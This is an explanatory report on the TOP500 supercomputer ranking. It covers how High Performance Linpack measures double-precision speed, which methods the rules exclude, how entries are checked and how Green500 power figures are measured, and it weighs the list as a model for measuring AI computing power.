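# The TOP500 as a model for measuring AI computing power, and what its double-precision rule would mean for AI systems

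## What is the TOP500, and why consider one for AI?

The TOP500 is a public ranking of the 500 fastest computers known to its compilers. It ranks them solely by their measured speed at solving a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The compilers have published two editions a year since June 1993, at the ISC High Performance conference in June and the SC conference in November. In the November 2026 edition, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), the Chinese machine LineShine kept first place with 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 billion billion operations per second. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, all at American national laboratories, came next, followed by Germany's JUPITER Booster. Only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history.

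### Origin and contents

The TOP500 replaced a simpler count that Hans Meuer had published every year since 1986. His count gave the number of vector computers (machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers) from each major manufacturer, and drew mainly on the Mannheim Supercomputer Seminar. By 1993 a count by manufacturer was no longer useful. TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* explains that the fastest models had become far faster than the slowest, and that massively parallel machines and powerful workstations had joined the market. The founders therefore decided to rank machines by measured speed, and gathered the data by sending a questionnaire to computing experts, scientists and manufacturers. They intended the list for people who bought, sold or used such computers and wanted to know how many there were, where they were located and what they were used for.

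In their call for entries, the compilers still give their aim as providing "a reliable basis for tracking and detecting trends" (TOP500, 2026). In TOP500's *About*, a text from about 2013, they credit the list's success to the analysis of data over time, and defend using a single test as the easiest way to start a competition between manufacturers, countries and sites. They also complain that politicians treat a machine's rank as valid for every kind of work, when it reflects only the machine's ability to solve linear equations.

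Each TOP500 entry describes the system as well as ranking it. In the June 2026 data from Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who now compile the list, LineShine's entry includes the site, town and country, the manufacturer, the processor, the year of installation (2025) and the area of use ("Research"). It also lists 13,789,440 processor cores, a power draw of 42,220 kilowatts, and the size of the problem in the timed run, about 37.6 million equations. Rmax, the speed measured with a program called High Performance Linpack (HPL), is 2.198 exaflop/s. Rpeak, the theoretical maximum calculated from the hardware's specifications, is 2.736 exaflop/s, so LineShine reached about 80% of its maximum. El Capitan would rank first on a list based on specifications, with an Rpeak of 2.821 exaflop/s, but its measured speed is only 1.809 exaflop/s.

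Some fields in these records are blank, such as the power figure for Microsoft's Eagle, which ranked seventh in June 2026. The records have no field for a machine's speed in the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses, although computers built for AI do enter the list. One of them, described on TOP500's page *Honhai Super AI Computing Center 1*, was built with NVIDIA H100 chips and fell from 212th place to 242nd between June and November 2025.

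### Speed and total work

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. According to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the list uses FLOP/s only for operations on 64-bit numbers.

The amount of computing that goes into an AI model is a total, known as training compute, and its unit is the FLOP. Speed and total are related as distance is to the speed of a car, through the time taken. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, convert one to the other by dividing a model's training compute by the length of the run in seconds, and then by the share of the chips' maximum speed that real training achieves. They put that share, the utilisation, at 40%:

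required peak speed = training compute ÷ (seconds × utilisation)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs a sustained speed of about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and so a cluster with a peak of about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A cluster half as fast could train the same model in 200 days. We can therefore use a cluster's speed to work out how soon its owner could train a given model, but not whether the owner has trained one. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs required.

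The number of operations and the number of operations per second are easy to confuse, partly because "FLOPS" can mean either "floating-point operations" or "floating-point operations per second". For example, the executive summary of the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the number of operations needed to train a model but gives the unit as operations per second.

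### Number formats

Computers store fractional numbers in a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the significand, which supplies the digits. For example, π is about +1.5708 × 2^1, so its exponent is 1 and its significand is 1.5708. The significand of an ordinary number always begins with 1, so the format leaves that digit out and stores only the fraction after it. The table shows how π is stored as the number of bits falls.

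| Format | Total bits | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | π as stored | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 1 / 11 / 52 | 3.141592653589793 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.140625 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (the E4M3 version) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 3.25 | 448 |

The error is 0.03% in BF16 and more than 3% in FP8. In a long physical simulation, small rounding errors can lead to a wrong answer. Training a neural network tolerates these errors better because it consists of many small corrections, each based on a noisy sample of the data.

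Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI, notes that number formats with more bits need more storage and more computing, so using fewer bits increases speed in two ways. A 16-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 64-bit one, so the same memory and wiring can deliver four times as many numbers each second. The arithmetic circuits shrink by an even larger factor. Long multiplication of two FP64 significands, each 53 bits with the leading 1, takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 one-bit products. BF16 has an 8-bit significand and needs 64 products, while FP8 needs 16. A chip designer can therefore fit many more low-precision multipliers into the same area of silicon, though the gain depends on how much of that area the designer gives to each format.

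Mixed-precision arithmetic can increase computing speed but reduce a model's accuracy. In *HPC AI500*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2021) compared training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in 32-bit arithmetic and in a mixture of precisions. The mixture more than doubled the operations per second but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.12% on one node (a single computer within the cluster) and by about 1% on four and eight nodes.

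AI developers have accepted that exchange. Pilz and colleagues describe a shift in training from 32-bit to 16-bit formats, and in part to 8-bit ones, between 2019 and 2025. The TOP500 still requires 64-bit arithmetic, usually called double precision, so the system it ranks first may not be a leading one for AI. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* calls LineShine, the list's leader, a genuine champion in double precision but not a world-leading machine for AI training. LineShine came fourth on HPL-MxP, a variant of HPL that does most of its calculations in low precision.

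### Training clusters

A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. The chips divide the work and must exchange results throughout the run, so a slow network leaves them idle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes high-bandwidth links as essential for using current techniques to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The largest cluster that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 AI chips and hardware worth an estimated $7 billion, and it required about 300 megawatts of power.

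Close networking is also why the speeds of separate machines do not simply add up. The OECD warns that ten supercomputers with the same combined Rmax as one large machine are not equivalent to it, because a single job cannot run across them. This limit may be weakening for AI. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages at individual sites to push companies to spread training runs over several sites. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus, so a list that adopted their definition would need a rule for runs that span more than one campus.

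### What a compute figure is for

Governments began to ask for such figures when they wrote national AI strategies without knowing what hardware they had. According to the OECD, they need to know how much AI computing power their country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with others. In VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs*, Jack Clark, who was then joining the OECD's task force on the subject, compared AI computing power to electricity and oil, which would be difficult to make policy around if nobody measured them. Pilz and colleagues mention a more practical use, planning electricity grids.

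Interest also comes from people who want to oversee AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says better visibility would let governments, among other things, estimate which actors can build capable systems and require cloud providers and developers to report training compute. Some laws already attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that regulators would benefit from knowing how many chips a particular training run used, since a developer could otherwise report only some of its training.

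A ranking, a statistical series and a regulatory register can all use the same number, but a flaw in that number affects them differently. If a test overstated every machine's speed by a factor of two, the order of the ranking and the growth rate in the series would not change. But a register with a legal threshold would include some machines that are actually too slow to meet it.

Missing machines affect a ranking and a statistical series differently. A ranking still correctly orders the machines that entered, though readers may mistake it for a ranking of all machines. When LineShine first reached the top in June 2026, experts told Reuters (2026) that the result might reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its standing in AI. A statistical series can tolerate gaps if the missing share stays about the same. If that share changes, movements in the series reflect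 decisions to publish as well as real growth. In April 2026 The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reported an official Chinese total of 1,882 exaflop/s, more than 6,000 times the country's total on the TOP500, but warned that the two were not directly comparable. The ratio implies a TOP500 total of about 0.3 exaflop/s. Two months later LineShine alone added seven times that amount, although it was installed in 2025.

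Even with fixed coverage, countries can rank differently depending on whether one counts their machines or adds up their performance. On the November 2022 list, the OECD counted 162 Chinese machines and 127 American ones, but the United States had 44% of the total Rmax and China had 11%.

A register is the hardest to get right, because it fails if the owner of a large cluster can stay out. Participation in the TOP500 is voluntary, which works well enough for a ranking but would not work for a register.

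### Earlier proposals

No government, international body or research group appears to have proposed a TOP500-style list of AI machines as a policy tool, though several have come close in different ways.

The OECD came closest. It called the lack of standardised measures of national AI computing power "a policy gap", and an annex to its 2023 report sets out indicators for discussion. For each country's large clusters, these include hardware details "like the specifications of a Top500 entry", scores on Linpack and on machine-learning tests, the rate of use, the cost and the ownership. The indicators were meant to assess national capacity, and the report does not propose a ranked public list of machines. At the start of the work, an OECD official told VentureBeat that economists could use a single metric for all nations, for example by comparing it with income inequality. But the 2023 report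 concluded that an all-encompassing unit had not been possible, and that companies regarded some of the necessary data as commercially sensitive. A later OECD method, described in *The geography of AI compute*, shows which types of chip are available at each location but not how many.

Lacking a better measure, analysts have used the TOP500. The OECD did so with caveats, noting that the list does not show AI capacity separately. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) cites TOP500 machines as background when comparing countries' infrastructure, but they do not affect the countries' scores.

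*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* includes an international registry of AI chips among its options. The registry would be a regulatory tool that tracks individual chips and does not measure their speed. Jiang and colleagues built a TOP500-style ranking of AI machines, scored by operations per second with a penalty for models that miss a target accuracy. They offered it to engineers as a benchmark and did not argue for using it in policy.

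Researchers outside the companies have begun to compile their own lists. Epoch AI maintains a public dataset of clusters, updated daily, with their performance, hardware, location, and estimated cost and power draw. Pilz and colleagues, whose data feed into Epoch AI's collection, estimated that they had captured 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. They relied mostly on company announcements and other public sources, and calculated speeds from chip specifications, so owners didn't have to run a test.

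Whether the TOP500 is a useful model for AI therefore depends on two questions. Would a voluntary public list with one measured figure per machine work for AI clusters, which belong mostly to competing companies? And should such a list keep the TOP500's rule of counting only 64-bit arithmetic?

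## How does the TOP500 turn a machine into one figure?

The TOP500 ranks machines by speed, which is a standard number of operations divided by the seconds a machine takes to solve a set of equations. Most operators run the test with HPL, a free program that also checks that the answer is accurate.

### Origin of the test

The test began as an appendix to the manual for LINPACK, a 1970s package of Fortran routines for solving linear equations. *The LINPACK Benchmark*, a 2013 MathWorks post by Cleve Moler, one of the package's developers, describes how the team asked two dozen universities and laboratories to time two of the routines on 100 equations. Jack Dongarra, another developer, then calculated each machine's speed by hand. The fastest, a Cray-1, ran at 14 million operations per second.

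The manual came out in 1979 with timings for 23 computers, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) calls the test "in some sense, an accident". Dongarra kept collecting results and added two larger tests as computers outgrew the first. Users could not change the program in the original test. The second test has 1,000 equations and lets users replace the part of the program that solves them. The third, which the TOP500 uses, also lets them choose the number of equations.

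### The run, step by step

HPL solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b. A is an n × n table, or matrix, of known coefficients, b is a list of n known numbers, and x is the list of n unknowns. HPL fills A and b with random numbers, so the equations describe no real problem. The matrix is dense, meaning that almost none of its coefficients are zero.

HPL first divides the matrix among the machine's nodes. It cuts the matrix into square blocks and deals them out in rotation to a grid of processes, which are copies of the program running side by side. Dongarra and colleagues illustrate this with four processes, P0 to P3, and a matrix of 16 blocks:

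| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | P0 | P1 | P0 | P1 |
| Row 2 | P2 | P3 | P2 | P3 |
| Row 3 | P0 | P1 | P0 | P1 |
| Row 4 | P2 | P3 | P2 | P3 |

HPL works from the top left of the matrix to the bottom right, finishing rows and columns as it goes. Halfway through, only the four blocks at the bottom right still need work, and each process holds one of them. If each process had received one solid quarter of the matrix, P3 would hold all four blocks and the other three processes would be idle.

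The next step is LU factorisation, a form of the elimination method that schools teach for simultaneous equations. It rewrites A as the product of two triangular matrices, L and U. Take a system of two equations:

x₁ + 3x₂ = 7
4x₁ + 2x₂ = 8

HPL finds the largest coefficient in the first column, which is 4, and moves that equation to the top, a step called partial pivoting. It then subtracts a quarter of the top equation from the other one, which removes x₁ and leaves 2.5x₂ = 5. L stores the multiplier, ¼, and U stores the remaining coefficients: 4, 2 and 2.5. Finally, back-substitution solves the equations from the bottom up, giving x₂ = 2 and then x₁ = 1.

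Partial pivoting ensures that no multiplier is larger than 1. Without it, a very small coefficient at the top would produce a very large multiplier, which would magnify rounding errors. According to Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500*, the test's designers chose matrices that force the program to swap rows.

On a large machine, HPL works through the matrix one panel, or strip of columns, at a time. According to Netlib's *HPL Algorithm*, one column of the process grid factorises the panel and sends the result to all the other processes, which use it to update their shares of the remaining matrix. This update is a large matrix multiplication and accounts for most of the arithmetic. No process can start the next update until it has the next factorised panel, so HPL can begin factorising that panel while the current update is still running.

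HPL starts all the nodes together and records the longest time any of them took to solve the equations. This excludes the time spent generating the matrix and checking the answer.

### Checking the answer

After the run, HPL generates A and b again, multiplies A by its computed x, and subtracts b. An exact answer would give zero everywhere. Rounding makes this impossible in practice, so HPL compares the largest error with what 64-bit rounding should produce. Netlib's *HPL_pdtest* gives the formula for this scaled residual:

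scaled residual = ‖Ax − b‖ ÷ (ε × (‖A‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × n)

For a list of numbers, the double bars mean the largest entry, ignoring signs. For a matrix, they mean the largest row total when all entries count as positive. ε is the relative rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing by these quantities lets the same limit apply to systems of any size. HPL prints PASSED if the scaled residual is below the limit and FAILED if it isn't. The limit is 16 in the HPL logs that the programmer BtbN (2020) posted online.

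A correct run passes easily. SCC23's *HPL rules and validation*, written for a student supercomputing contest, gives a sample result with a scaled residual of 0.0020152, about 8,000 times below that limit. If the same machine had used only 32-bit arithmetic, where ε is about 540 million times larger, we would expect a scaled residual of around one million. Moler recalls that large residuals also revealed hardware or system faults more than once.

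The residual cannot show how the machine reached its answer. A program could solve the equations roughly in low precision, improve the answer afterwards, and still pass. The TOP500 therefore needs separate rules about the method.

### Counting the operations

HPL does not count the operations that a machine performs. It uses a formula that depends only on n. When the program eliminates one unknown from m equations, it has to update about m² coefficients, and each update takes one multiplication and one subtraction. This makes 2m² operations. The next elimination involves one equation fewer, so the total is

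2 × (n² + (n − 1)² + … + 1) ≈ 2/3 n³

The remaining steps, including back-substitution, add an amount proportional to n². Dongarra and colleagues give every run credit for 2/3 n³ + 2n² operations. The TOP500's rules write the count as 2/3 n³ + O(n²), where O(n²) stands for any terms that grow no faster than n². These terms hardly matter in a large run, since even with 1,000 equations 2n² adds only 0.3%. The machine's speed is then

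speed = (2/3 n³ + 2n²) ÷ seconds

The operation count excludes extra work. For example, HPL repeats one part of each update on several processes because this is faster than sending the result between them. The repeated operations take time but are not counted.

The sample run in SCC23's instructions had 102,144 equations and took 514.92 seconds. The cube of 102,144 is about 1.066 × 10¹⁵, and two thirds of that is 7.105 × 10¹⁴ operations. Dividing by 514.92 seconds gives 1.380 × 10¹² operations per second, or 1,380 gigaflop/s, which matches the printed result. The matrix has about 10.4 billion entries of 8 bytes each, so it takes up 83 gigabytes.

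By the same formula, LineShine needed about 3.56 × 10²² operations to solve its 37,647,359 equations, whose matrix takes up 11.3 petabytes. At 2.198 exaflop/s, the run took about four and a half hours.

### Rmax, Nmax, N½ and Rpeak

The TOP500 publishes up to four figures from this procedure. The values in the table come from TOP500's entry for LineShine.

| Figure | Meaning | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
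| Rmax | Highest speed measured | 2.198 exaflop/s |
| Nmax | Number of equations in the run that gave Rmax | 37,647,359 |
| N½ | Number of equations at which the machine reaches half of Rmax | 29,880,729 |
| Rpeak | Theoretical maximum speed | 2.736 exaflop/s |

Rpeak is calculated without running the machine. It is the number of 64-bit operations the hardware can complete in one clock cycle, multiplied by the number of cycles per second. LineShine's cores run at 1.55 billion cycles per second, so its Rpeak implies 128 operations per core per cycle.

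El Capitan reaches 64% of its Rpeak, while LineShine reaches 80%. A shortfall like El Capitan's is normal for machines that combine ordinary processors with accelerators. In *Confessions of an Accidental Benchmarker*, slides for a 2013 conference, Dongarra, Luszczek and Heroux wrote that such machines reached only half to two thirds of their peak.

N½ is the problem size at which a machine reaches half of its top speed. Dongarra and colleagues measured it on 64 processors of a Compaq cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The processors reached 26 gigaflop/s with 5,000 equations, 45 with 10,000, 61 with 25,000 and 67.5 with 53,000. N½ was about 5,700 equations, roughly a ninth of Nmax.

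LineShine's N½ is 79% of its Nmax, which would mean that the machine doubled its speed between 30 and 38 million equations, and that is hard to believe. The published N½ also equals Nmax divided by the cube root of 2, rounded to the nearest whole number. A problem of that size needs half as many operations as the full run, but that doesn't mean the machine solves it at half the speed. Someone therefore probably calculated the figure instead of measuring it, so it can't be used to judge how LineShine performs on smaller problems.

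### Why submitters choose n and tune the code

Submitters may choose n because the speed of any large machine depends heavily on it. The number of operations grows with n³ but the amount of data only with n², so as n rises, the machine does more arithmetic for each number it moves, and the time spent moving data matters less. The sample run needed about 68,000 operations for every entry in the matrix, while LineShine's needed 25 million.

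In one series of runs logged by BtbN, speed rose with the number of equations, from 6 gigaflop/s with 1,000 equations to 757 with 10,000 and 28,674 with 878,400. Any fixed number of equations would be too small for some machines on the list or too large for the memory of others. On the old test with 100 equations, the NEC SX-5, a vector supercomputer, reached only 10.7% of its peak.

Memory limits the choice of n. If the matrix does not fit, the machine has to move parts of it to disk and slows down sharply. Netlib advises filling about 80% of the memory. Time also limits n, because doubling the number of equations takes eight times as many operations. According to the 2013 slides, the run on Sequoia, an American machine that led the list in June 2012, took about 23 hours and cost about $8,600 in energy. A machine at the Japanese space agency JAXA took 60.5 hours, the longest run in the slides.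 Titan, which succeeded Sequoia at the top of the list, finished in under an hour but solved about a third as many equations as Sequoia.

Submitters may also tune HPL by setting the block size, the shape of the process grid, the method of factorising a panel and the way processes pass panels on. Netlib describes all combinations of these settings as equally accurate. It generally advises using blocks between 32 and 256 numbers wide and a nearly square grid, but the best settings depend on the machine and its network, so operators have to find them by experiment.

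HPL leaves the matrix multiplication to a separate library, which manufacturers usually write for their own hardware. LineShine's entry lists a local version of OpenBLAS, a widely used mathematics library, and message-passing software adapted to the machine's network. Submitters can also replace HPL itself, which Dongarra and colleagues describe as a guideline. However, *HPL* (Petitet, Whaley and colleagues, 2018) is free, and most submitters use it.

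The freedom to tune the code follows from the aim of the test. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* defines its measure as the best performance a machine can achieve on the problem. Code written for one type of processor would put every other type at a disadvantage, so without tuning, the score would partly reflect how closely each machine resembled the one the programmers had in mind. But tuning also makes Rmax depend on the engineers' skill and patience, so two identical machines can get different scores if one team has more time to experiment.

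### Methods that the rules exclude

Submitters have much less freedom in the mathematics. They must use LU factorisation with partial pivoting, and the method must take 2/3 n³ + O(n²) operations in 64-bit arithmetic. The rules name three methods that this excludes, and TOP500 says it excludes all three to obtain "a comparable set of performance numbers across all computers".

These rules are needed because the formula for speed uses the same operation count for every run with a given n. A method that did less work, or easier work, would therefore make the machine appear faster.

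**Fast matrix multiplication.** To multiply two large n × n matrices, a program can cut each into quarters and multiply the quarters together. The ordinary method needs eight of these smaller multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven, plus some extra additions. The program can apply his method again to the quarters, and then to their quarters, so the number of operations grows more slowly than n³.

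If a submitter used Strassen's method once, the matrix multiplications would take about seven eighths of the usual work but still be counted in full, which would overstate their speed by up to 14%. Five rounds could almost double the reported speed, and a machine might appear to exceed its Rpeak. Netlib explains that the method "will distort the true execution rate" and that the numerical error can be 10 to 100 times greater than with ordinary multiplication.

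**Low precision with later refinement.** A program can get a rough answer quickly by factorising the matrix in, for example, 16-bit arithmetic. It then calculates the remaining error in 64-bit arithmetic, uses the rough factors to compute a correction, and repeats these two steps until the answer is accurate. The result can pass the residual test, but the machine would receive credit for 64-bit operations after doing nearly all of the work in 16 bits. The separate HPL-MxP ranking allows this method.

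Software can also emulate 64-bit arithmetic by combining many operations on small integers. According to *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025), the 8-bit integer units in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips are rated at well over 100 times the speed of the 64-bit units, so emulation could be faster even though each result takes many steps. The score would then depend mainly on the integer units, which the TOP500 is not meant to measure.

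These rules make sense only because the TOP500 uses the equations as a standard task for measuring the speed of 64-bit arithmetic. A scientist who just needed the solution would have no reason to refuse a faster method that was accurate enough.

### Dense equations and HPCG

Critics have long objected that this standard task overstates machines' performance, because few real problems are so easy to run at high speed. Moler agrees. When the team wrote LINPACK, multiplication was slow compared with fetching numbers from memory, and a machine's LINPACK speed was a good guide to its speed on more complicated work. By 2013, memory access usually took longer than arithmetic. Moler adds that most large matrices in practice are sparse, meaning nearly all their entries are zero. In a weather model, for example, the temperature at one point depends directly on only a few neighbouring points.

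Dongarra and colleagues went further in their 2013 slides, arguing that HPL no longer predicted the ranking of machines on real applications as well as it had in the early 1990s, and that a machine designed for a high score could be the wrong design for its users. They also complained that buyers based decisions on one number, and that runs lasting days wasted time on a valuable machine. Some centres had already stopped aiming for a high score. HPCwire's *Alternatives Emerge as Linpack Loses Ground* (2013) reported that NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, had chosen to focus on real application performance.

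Michael Heroux and Dongarra therefore proposed a second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG). *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* states that the aim is a closer match with the performance of scientific applications. HPCG solves a sparse system by starting with a guess and improving it repeatedly. Each round reads the matrix from memory but does very little arithmetic with each entry, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

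HPCG's rules are stricter than HPL's in some respects. HPCG's guidance requires official runs to last at least 30 minutes, with an exception for some machines already in service, and to fill at least a quarter of the memory. All arithmetic must be in 64 bits. Submitters may not compress the data or store it in a form that suits only this matrix, because either would reduce the data movement that the test is meant to measure.

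The scores are far lower than on HPL. The table gives selected results from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), published in June.

| Machine | HPL rank | HPCG rank | Rmax (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of Rmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 1 | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2 | 2 | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 9 | 3 | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 3 | 4 | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
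| Aurora | 4 | 6 | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| CHIE-4 | 21 | 8 | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

LineShine leads both the HPL and HPCG rankings, and still did in November 2026, so its first place does not depend on dense equations. Other machines perform very differently on the two benchmarks. Aurora is more than twice as fast as Japan's Fugaku on HPL but only about a third as fast on HPCG. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built with NVIDIA's B200 chips, ranks 21st on HPL and eighth on HPCG. Some machines have no HPCG result, including JUPITER Booster, fifth on HPL, which had none by June.

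The objection to dense matrices is weaker for AI, because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying dense matrices, which is also the main work in HPL. In this respect, HPL resembles AI training more closely than HPCG does. The larger mismatch between HPL and AI training is in the precision of the arithmetic.

The TOP500 founders write that the test's result does not reflect overall performance, "as no single number ever can". Dongarra told The Next Platform that Linpack "was never meant to be an application proxy". The founders chose it because it was well defined, easy to optimise and demanding enough to require a computer whose parts work well together. According to the 2013 slides, HPL is also easy to run and check, and a machine that does badly on it will probably disappoint its users on other work too.

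They also wanted to keep HPL because of its long record. In June 1993 the leading machine, a CM-5 from Thinking Machines, reached about 60 gigaflop/s. LineShine is about 37 million times as fast, so the top speed has doubled roughly every 16 months for 33 years. A new test would have no results for most of the machines in between.

This is a good reason to keep the test in a historical series, but the complaint about buyers still stands, because they need to know how a machine will handle their own work. The series also needs care when read as a history of hardware, because the leading machine now solves 720 times as many equations as in 1993, and Moler attributes part of the long-term growth in LINPACK speeds to better algorithms. The record therefore shows what the best engineers could get from the best machines on one fixed type of problem, and its figures remain comparable only if the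 rules on method do not change.

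## Who checks the figures?

Whoever enters a machine in the TOP500, whether a user or a manufacturer, runs the HPL benchmark themselves, describes the machine in a web form and reports the result to Jack Dongarra. HPL's residual test can show that the answer was accurate, but not which machine produced it or whether the submitter used the permitted method. The list's compilers are left to check those points.

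### Checks by the compilers

In its call for participation, TOP500 describes two routine checks. The compilers compare different sources of information about the machines, and they draw a random sample from the 500 systems. For each system in the sample, they ask whoever supplied the information to put them in direct contact with the site so that it can confirm the information. This check matters most when a manufacturer has reported a customer's machine.

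The compilers use the sample to judge the quality of the whole list. They don't give its size. Such a sample can reveal widespread misreporting but will usually miss a single false entry. If they picked 50 of the 500 machines, for example, they would have a one-in-ten chance of picking any particular false entry. If 25 entries were false, they would pick at least one about 93% of the time.

The compilers also reserve the right to verify any HPL result independently. They have little time to do so before publication. For the November 2026 list, they accepted new results until 1 November, and the conference where they present the list began on 15 November. Repeating a run would also take a large machine out of service for hours.

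Prometeus GmbH, the company that operates the TOP500, makes the final decision. Submitters agree that it may include, rank or leave out a machine as it sees fit, that it may remove one without notice or reason, and that these decisions are "not subject to judicial review". After publication, the compilers depend partly on readers to find errors. They warn that "errors are bound to exist" despite every attempt at verification, and ask readers to report them.

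### Eligibility rules

An accurate figure can still mislead if someone built the machine only to obtain it. The TOP500 therefore accepts only general-purpose systems, which can solve a range of scientific problems. The compilers disqualify any machine designed specifically for Linpack, or whose major purpose is a high rank. A machine must also be persistent, meaning available for use for an extended period, which excludes a cluster assembled for the test and then taken apart. The compilers may refuse a machine if they suspect that it breaks these conditions, even without proof.

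Under another rule, the machines that a manufacturer keeps at its own sites may account for at most 5% of the total performance it has installed. If a company's machines had a combined speed of 1,000 petaflop/s, no more than 50 petaflop/s could be on its own premises. The compilers round in the company's favour. They give the market statistics as their reason for the rule. Without the limit, a manufacturer could connect unsold hardware, run HPL and appear to have a larger share of the market.

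The limit does not apply to machines at customers' sites, and manufacturers can fill places on the list with those too. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) complained that Lenovo was stuffing the list with "web hosting style clusters". It found fewer of them among that edition's 48 new systems than in earlier editions, but reported no exclusions and no change to the rules. The number seems to have fallen because Lenovo submitted fewer.

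These clusters may not have broken any rule. A web-hosting cluster can run scientific software even if its owner never does, and it stays in service for years. But the compilers say the list is for systems "in common use for high end applications", which hardly describes web hosting. They could have used their discretion to exclude such clusters.

The speeds may all have been correct, so checking the HPL runs would not have settled the complaint. Web-hosting clusters skew the list's statistics. They generally use Ethernet, the ordinary networking standard, and ServeTheHome notes that Ethernet had been by far the most common network among new systems on many previous lists. Someone studying how scientists connect their computers could draw the wrong conclusion from those statistics.

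### Power measurements and the Green500

Submitters have had more room to influence the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency. Its score is HPL speed divided by electric power. Speed is always measured on the whole machine over the whole calculation, but power often isn't. A large machine can draw several megawatts, and many sites have no meter that separates it from the rest of the building. The rules therefore let sites measure the power of part of the machine and scale up the result.

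The EE HPC Working Group, which focuses on energy-efficient supercomputing, developed the measurement method with the two lists and defined three levels of quality. The table compares the original Level 1 rules with the later ones. *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose and colleagues, 2015) examines the original rules. *Status of L1/L2/L3 Submissions* (Bates, Feng and colleagues, 2021), presented at a Green500 session, describes the later rules.

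| | Original Level 1 | Level 1 in 2021 | Level 2 in 2021 | Level 3 in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of the machine | 1/64 of the nodes or 2 kW, whichever is larger | 1/10 of the machine, 15 nodes or 2 kW, whichever is largest | 1/8 of the machine, 15 nodes or 10 kW, whichever is largest | All of it |
| Parts included | Compute nodes | Compute nodes and network | All parts in use, some by estimate | All parts in use, with no estimates |
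| Time covered | At least a minute and about a fifth of the calculation | The whole calculation | The full run | The full run |

The original Level 1 let submitters choose which fifth of the calculation to measure, as long as they avoided the first and last tenths. On older machines the choice made little difference. Scogland and colleagues compared the average power of four machines at different stages of an HPL run:

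| Machine | Average power over the whole calculation (kW) | First fifth, compared with that average | Last fifth, compared with that average | Length of run (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosse | 399 | −0.2% | −0.1% | 7 |
| Sequoia-25 | 11,503 | +1.1% | −2.3% | 28 |
| Piz Daint | 833 | +4.8% | −16.2% | 1.5 |
| L-CSC | 59 | +8.1% | −20.8% | 1.5 |

Colosse and Sequoia-25 used only ordinary processors, and their power draw stayed almost level during the run. Piz Daint and L-CSC also had graphics processors (GPUs). Near the end of a run, little of the matrix is left to solve, so the GPUs have too little work. L-CSC drew 27% less power in the last fifth of the calculation than in the first fifth.

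Submitters took advantage of this. The team behind the TSUBAME-KFC cluster reduced its measured power by 10.9% for the November 2013 list by choosing the most favourable period. L-CSC, which ranked first a year later, could have improved its reported efficiency by 23.9% in the same way. Its lead over the third-placed machine was less than 20%, so the choice of period could have decided the top places. An operator could also lower the processors' speed and voltage for part of the run and measure power only during that part.

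Choosing which nodes to measure caused a separate problem, because nominally identical nodes draw different amounts of power. On the six machines that Scogland and colleagues studied, the standard deviation was between 1.5% and 2.8% of the average. For a random sample from a large machine, the number of nodes needed for a given accuracy, with 95% confidence, is approximately

nodes = (1.96 × standard deviation as % of average ÷ permitted error in %)²

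With a standard deviation of 2% and a permitted error of 1%, this gives 15.4, so 16 nodes are enough. The number of nodes needed hardly depends on the machine's size, so requiring a fixed share of 1/64 worked badly. That rule required only 4 nodes on a 210-node machine, and the estimate could be off by 3.2%. On an 18,688-node machine it required 292, many more than necessary, for an error of 0.2%.

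The formula also assumes that the operator picks nodes at random. On L-CSC, software could identify the chips that needed the least voltage, so an operator could have measured only the most efficient nodes. Fan power mattered even more, varying by over 100 watts per node with temperature and load.

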